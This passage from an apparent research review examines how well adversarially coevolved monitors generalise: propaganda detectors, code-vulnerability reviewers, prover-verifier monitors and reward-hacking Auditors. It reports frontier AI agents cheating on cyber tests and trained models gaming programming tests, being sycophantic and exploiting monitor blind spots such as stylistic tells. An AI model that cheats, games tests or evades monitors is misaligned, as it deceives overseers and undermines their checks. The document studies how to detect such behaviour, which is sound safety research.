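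How often agents cheat depends on the task as well as the model. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, five models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of 475 runs each, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In Vaid's networks, cheating reached 30% on the first problem when honest agents stayed silent, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. A designer who measured the prevalence of cheating on one problem would have badly misjudged it on the other.

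When violations are rare, lowering the false-alarm rate raises the share of correct flags far more than catching more violations does. If the monitor caught every one of GPT-6.2 Astra's violations, that share would rise only from 6% to 7%. For half of the monitor's flags to be correct while it still catches 85% of violations, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.7%. Confirming a rate that low requires testing the monitor on around 440 independent acceptable solutions with no false alarms.

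## Do evolved monitors catch solutions they have never met?

Evolved monitors usually catch more unfamiliar violations than monitors trained on fixed examples, but they still do worse on these than on familiar ones. Coevolving a monitor with one kind of opponent helped only slightly, and the largest improvements came from training against many kinds. A major risk is that a monitor learns its training opponents' style instead of what makes their solutions violations.

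### Ten games against simulated propagandists

Tian and Rizoiu ran the most detailed test, using 20 campaigns from Twitter's archive of state-backed propaganda. They trained on 12 campaigns and held out the other eight. Some of the held-out campaigns came from actors in the training set, and others came from new actors.

Each simulated account begins by imitating real campaign accounts. At every step it picks an emotion, chooses between an original post and a retweet, and decides how long to wait, from ten seconds to a day. A frozen language model then writes the text. The detector reads the account's history one post at a time and can flag the account, pass it, or wait for another post for a small penalty. The acceptable accounts belong to real users with similar topics and activity levels.

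Nine of the ten games pair one of three starting points for the simulated account with one of three rewards. The account starts as a plain imitator, as an imitator with extra training to attract engagement, or as one that has practised evading a fixed detector. Its reward depends on evasion, engagement or both. In the tenth game, the imitator never adapts.

Each game trains its own detector. To compare the accounts, Tian and Rizoiu played the final accounts from every game against the final detectors from every game, which makes 100 pairings. If $M_{kj}$ is the share of accounts from game $k$ that detector $j$ passes, the difficulty of those accounts is

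$$\bar M_k = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} M_{kj}$$

The last stage trains one new detector on all ten kinds of account. Coevolution supplied these accounts, but they no longer adapt, so the final detector doesn't coevolve with them. The curriculum starts with the easiest kind and adds the next easiest once the detector's miss and false-alarm rates are both low enough, or once a time limit runs out. Training picks kind $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat M_k}$, where $\hat M_k$ is the detector's current miss rate on that kind. With $\lambda = 5$, a kind that the detector misses 40% of the time appears 4.5 times as often as one that it misses 10% of the time.

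### Results on unseen actors

The table gives $F_1$ scores on test sets with equal numbers of propaganda and genuine accounts, where guessing scores about 0.5. IOHunter is a published detector that combines a language model with the links between accounts and is trained without coevolution.

| Training | Familiar actors | Unseen actors | Unseen actors, later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One archived campaign | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
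| 12 archived campaigns | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Coevolution with plain imitators | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Coevolution with engagement-trained accounts | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Coevolution with evasion-trained accounts | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| All ten kinds, hardest first | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| All ten kinds, random order | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| All ten kinds, easiest first | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
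| IOHunter | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Coevolution with one kind of account added only 0.02 to 0.05 to the score on unseen actors and slightly lowered the score on familiar ones. Tian and Rizoiu trained each detector five times, and scores on unseen actors typically varied by 0.03 to 0.05 between runs, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

Training on all ten kinds in random order raised the score to 0.74, and starting with the easiest raised it to 0.81. Starting with the hardest did no better than training on one kind. One possible reason is disengagement, since a new detector may fail on nearly all of the hardest accounts.

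Increasing the real data from one archived campaign to 12 raised the score on unseen actors by 0.19, and adding the curriculum raised it by another 0.19.

The curriculum detector's lead over IOHunter is only 0.02, which could easily be chance. IOHunter uses complete histories and compares accounts with one another, whereas the curriculum detector classifies each account alone and can do so before the history ends. The result is strong for a detector that uses so little information, but it doesn't show that coevolution beats a good conventional method.

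The curriculum improved detection most for campaigns that the training data covered least. Compared with static training on the same 12 campaigns, it raised the score by 0.13 for Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA), which the training data covered well, and by 0.24 for an operation in Ghana and Nigeria, which the training data didn't include. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the curriculum-trained detector caught 73% of accounts run by the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, compared with 42% for the static detector. The GRU accounts mostly wrote original posts, and only 14% of their output was retweets.

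These test groups are small. The GRU archive has 51 accounts, so the two detectors caught about 37 and 21 of them. The Ghana and Nigeria campaign has 70 accounts, and another held-out campaign, from Saudi Arabia, has 33. Repeating the training five times shows how much the detectors vary between runs, but not how much the results would change with other actors.

### Attacks on the finished detector

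Tian and Rizoiu also report that the curriculum reduced the miss rate on adaptive accounts from 43% to 15%. That test used new histories from the same simulated accounts the detector had trained on, so it is weak evidence of how the detector would handle new opponents. Their re-attack test is more informative because they froze four detectors and trained fresh accounts for 100 iterations to evade each one. The table shows each detector's miss rate on the original accounts, then on the fresh ones.

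| Frozen detector | Plain imitators | Engagement-trained accounts | Evasion-trained accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 archived campaigns | 41% → 78% | 28% → 52% | 46% → 81% |
| Coevolution with evasion-trained accounts | 33% → 64% | 24% → 41% | 19% → 31% |
| All ten kinds, random order | 22% → 37% | 17% → 26% | 21% → 34% |
| All ten kinds, easiest first | 15% → 23% | 12% → 18% | 16% → 22% |

The curriculum detector held up best. The detector that had coevolved only with evasion-trained accounts was much more specialised. It missed 31% of fresh attackers that also started as evasion-trained accounts, but 64% of those that started as plain imitators. The $F_1$ scores show the same pattern. The three detectors that each coevolved with one kind of account averaged 0.77 against that kind and about 0.56 against the other two, which is hardly better than guessing.

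The re-attack was fairly mild. The fresh accounts had the same three starting points and the same choices of emotion, post type and timing as the training accounts, so they could not try tactics outside that range. The results also depended on the test data. On a separate validation set, two of the attacks pushed the random-order detector's miss rate above 50%, although it ended at 34% and 37% on the main test set.

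None of these tests used real accounts that were adapting to the detector. The unseen actors were real but had posted years earlier, and the accounts that did adapt were simulated. The test sets were also balanced, so the detector's flags would be much less reliable if propagandists were rare, as in the earlier prevalence example.

### Predicting where a detector will fail

A designer who can't test every new group might want to know which ones to test first. Tian and Rizoiu propose a measure of behavioural distance that needs no labels. They train one imitation policy on each group's posting histories, show both policies the same situations, and compare what each would do next:

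$$d(A,B) = \mathbb{E}\big[J_{\text{emotion}} + J_{\text{type}} + W_{\text{timing}}\big]$$

The two $J$ terms measure how much the policies' probabilities differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The $W$ term measures the difference in waiting times, rising by 1 for each tenfold difference.

Across 18 pairs of training and test groups, the rank correlation between distance and $F_1$ was −0.58, so detectors tended to do worse on more distant groups. The pairs reuse the same few groups, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent pairs would be.

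The distance measure has clear exceptions. The GRU was the closest group to the IRA, at a distance of 0.42, and an IRA-trained detector transferred to it better than to any other group. But the static detector trained on 12 campaigns missed 58% of GRU accounts. For the Chinese group, both distances were above the median and both scores were low, as the measure predicts. However, the detector trained on the GRU, the more distant of the two, did slightly better than the one trained on the IRA. A designer can use the measure to decide what to test first, but still has to run the tests.

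### Reviewing code from unfamiliar applications

Pahwa and colleagues found a much larger gap between familiar and unfamiliar solutions. They trained their main code reviewer on one web application written in TypeScript, then tested it on four unseen applications in three other languages. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of flawed changes the reviewer flags and the share of safe changes it passes. Random guessing scores 50%.

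| Training | Training application | Unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Labelled security examples | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| One attacker and one defender | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Populations of attackers and defenders | 87.0% | 64.8% |

Population training added 25.6 points on the training application and 8.9 points on the others, so only about a third of the improvement carried over. Moving to held-out files within the training application lowered the score by only 1.6 points, so most of the drop on the other applications came from changing the application and its language. At a 10% false alarm rate, the reviewer caught 84% of flawed changes in the training application and 53% in the unseen ones.

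Much of the improvement came from the opponent's ability to adapt. A reviewer trained against a frozen attacker scored 60.8% on the unseen applications, only 1.5 points more than one trained on labelled examples. Adding six applications and five kinds of flaw to the training data also helped, raising the score from 64.8% to 67.6%. Most of that gain was in code that checks user permissions.

A separate model, which searched whole code repositories, was tested on 172 published security advisories from the VulnGym benchmark. Neither the advisories nor their repositories appeared in its training. It found 23 of the flaws after population training on the broader set of applications, 10 after supervised training, and 7 with no training. Training against an artificial attacker thus helped the model find real flaws, but it still missed 87% of them.

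Evidence from mathematics supports the same conclusion, though less directly. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a monitor to score individual reasoning steps while a generator learned to write deceptive errors. A solver was 3.4 percentage points more accurate on average with this monitor than with the strongest comparable one, and 5.3 points more accurate on tasks unlike those in training. These figures measure the solver's accuracy, so they don't show how many errors the monitor missed.

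### Searching for messages that fool a frozen monitor

Anil and colleagues also re-attacked the frozen monitor without training a new opponent. They removed the prover and searched directly for messages that would make the monitor output "yes". This test is harder for the monitor in one respect, because the search can tailor a message to each question without having to learn a general strategy.

They ran it on two small tasks from earlier: the single-bit game, here with 16 possible messages, and the search for a coloured plus sign. For comparison, they trained a second monitor with a cooperative prover, whose goal was always for the monitor to be right.

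The monitor trained against an adversarial prover and the one trained cooperatively both answered every yes question correctly. The cooperatively trained monitor also accepted every false claim. The adversarially trained monitor rejected every false claim from a retrained prover and every one found by direct search, except in the image task, where searched messages fooled it about 1% of the time. The paper's tables report the cooperatively trained monitor's result as a precision of zero, which is impossible for a monitor that gets every yes question right. The captions also call the measure specificity, the share of no questions answered correctly, which fits the numbers.

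The comparison shows that training with a partner is not enough if the partner never tries to deceive. High accuracy during training can hide this weakness, because a monitor may rely on a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happens to reveal the right answer. A message found by search doesn't have to contain the tell. However, both tasks allow very few tricks, so success on them is weak evidence of how well a monitor would work on long programs.

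### From one kind of reward hacking to another

Beigi and colleagues changed the kind of violation, rather than its source as in the tests so far. They trained the Auditor on one of three problems (sycophancy, needlessly long answers or gaming of programming tests) and tested it on the other two.

The Auditor's detection score is its AUC, the chance that it rates a random genuine answer above a random exploit, so 0.5 is guessing. The Auditor scored 0.79 to 0.84 on the problem it was trained on. It scored 0.75 to 0.77 when trained on sycophancy and tested on long answers, or the reverse, but only 0.55 to 0.62 when transferred to or from programming.

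They also used each Auditor to adjust rewards while training a new model. The table shows how the resulting models behaved.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Answer length, in tokens | Programs that gamed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Long answers | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Gaming of programming tests | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |
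| All three | 39.2% | 165 | 21.4% |

The Auditor trained on long answers reduced sycophancy 89% as much as the specialised Auditor did, but the one trained on sycophancy achieved only 31% of the possible reduction in gaming.

Even these partial reductions may overstate how well detection transfers. An Auditor that flags answers almost at random still lowers the rewards for exploits along with those for other answers, which can weaken the pressure to exploit. In a separate experiment, Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor on randomly chosen examples of supposed exploits. Its AUC was only 0.58, yet it cut sycophancy from 67.6% to 49.2%. AUC is therefore a better guide than the reduction in exploits to whether an Auditor detects a new kind of violation.

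Reward hacking seems to spread between these problems more easily than the ability to detect it. A Hacker trained only on sycophancy gamed programming tests 28.3% of the time, up from 4.2%, even though its training didn't reward this. A designer who trains an Auditor on one problem may therefore need it to catch others it can barely recognise. Training on all three avoided most of this weakness, but this required the designer to know the problems in advance.

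### What a variety of opponents contributes

Board games allow cleaner comparisons because a researcher can change only the training opponents. Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec (2013), in *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning*, trained two groups of Othello players with the same learning method. They selected players in the first group by their results against a fixed, hand-designed player, and players in the second by their results against one another.

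With the largest networks, the first group scored about 80% against the fixed player, and the second, coevolved group scored between 65% and 70%. The coevolved players did better against unfamiliar opponents, winning the direct tournament and scoring roughly 5 to 10 percentage points more against 14 top entries from an online league. The league ranked entries by their results against the same fixed player, so the first group's best member took first place despite being less versatile.

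The fixed player made 10% of its moves at random, but this wasn't enough to prevent overfitting. Szubert and colleagues suggest that the coevolved opponents generalised better because they behaved in more varied ways, but didn't measure this. The later Othello experiments by Jaśkowski and colleagues fit that explanation, since players trained without coevolution against many random opponents had the best average score. A changing set of opponents may matter mainly because it contains many different ones.

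More variety doesn't always help, however. In *Generalization and Diversity in Co-evolutionary Learning*, Chong, Tiňo and Yao tried several ways of keeping a population diverse in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, including fitness sharing, the limit on how hard opponents press, and higher mutation rates. They tested the evolved strategies on 100,000 random opponents and on a small set of strong ones. Greater diversity didn't reliably make individual strategies generalise better.

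Specialisation could help the population as a whole. When different members specialised in beating different opponents, the group beat more opponents than any one member did. But Chong and colleagues assumed a perfect selector that always picks the best member for each opponent. Choosing which monitor to trust on each solution is nearly as hard as judging the solution correctly. Flagging a solution whenever any monitor flags it is more practical, but it raises the false-alarm rate. Ten monitors with independent false-alarm rates of 5% would together flag about 40% of acceptable solutions.

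Pahwa and colleagues found that diversity had a modest effect in language models. Their method normally replaces the weakest attackers and defenders and favours those that differ from their peers. Removing these two features lowered the reviewer's score on unseen applications by 1.2 points and the number of concealment methods in use from 5.4 to 3.2 out of six.

### Learning the opponent's style

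A monitor learns whatever best separates violations from acceptable work in training, and that may be something irrelevant. Suppose 98% of training violations have an unusual layout, which also appears in 1% of acceptable solutions. Suppose also that checking for the violation itself catches 80% of violations and raises false alarms on 5% of acceptable solutions. Training then favours layout, which gives a balanced accuracy of 98.5%, compared with 87.5% for the real check. Once the monitor relies on layout, it misses only 2% of training violations, so it has few missed violations left to learn from. If a new source uses that layout in 1% of its solutions, violating or not, the monitor catches 1% of its violations.

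Coevolution should discourage such shortcuts, because an opponent that changes its layout will evade the monitor and earn more reward. But this works only for features that the opponent can change and has a reason to. The wrong reward can leave obvious differences in place, as in Kirchner and colleagues' flat-penalty experiment, where a tiny classifier could tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that monitors in simultaneous prover-verifier training can rely on stylistic cues that don't transfer. It also reports that letting the sneaky prover first see and copy the helpful one's work reduces the problem.

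A frozen language model wrote all the simulated propagandists' posts, so they couldn't change their writing style, and the detector might have learned to recognise it. Tian and Rizoiu checked this by removing the text from the detector's input and, separately, by having the same model rewrite the genuine users' posts. Neither change moved any main result by more than 2 points, so writing style explains little of the detector's success.

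Pahwa and colleagues reduced the risk by having the attacker write both the flawed changes and the safe ones, so a reviewer couldn't succeed just by recognising the attacker's code. They also checked a simpler shortcut, judging changes by the size and number of edits, and it was only 52.4% accurate.

Beigi and colleagues selected examples of exploits partly by a "preference direction", the difference between the reward model's internal activity for a preferred answer and for a rejected one. The Auditor could therefore have learned to measure only that direction. To check, they built a test set that reversed the usual pattern, so that exploits lined up with the direction and genuine answers didn't. The AUC of a classifier that used only the direction fell from 0.64 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. The Auditor's AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79.

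That rules out one shortcut, but the Auditor may have used another. Its genuine training examples came from an existing dataset, while the Hacker wrote the exploits, so some of the Auditor's accuracy may come from recognising who wrote an answer.

### Conditions linked to transfer

In the table, "tested" means that an experiment varied the condition and measured the monitor on unfamiliar solutions or fresh attacks.

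| Condition | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training includes several kinds of opponent | Tested | It beat training with one kind in the propaganda study |
| Opponents arrive from easiest to hardest | Tested in one study | Tian and Rizoiu compared three orders |
| The opponent adapts to the monitor | Tested | Pahwa and colleagues compared a frozen attacker |
| The opponent tries to deceive the monitor | Tested on small tasks | Anil and colleagues compared a cooperative prover |
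| Training draws on more real sources | Tested | More campaigns and more applications both helped |
| New violations resemble those in training | Partly tested | Transfer was better between similar problems, and behavioural distance predicted it imperfectly |
| Style doesn't reveal which solutions are violations | Tested on one task | The evidence comes from one experiment on hidden flaws in code |
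| Varied behaviour explains why coevolved opponents teach better | Conjectured | Szubert and colleagues didn't measure the variety |
| Resistance to simulated attackers carries over to real ones | Conjectured | No experiment here used real opponents that were adapting to the monitor |
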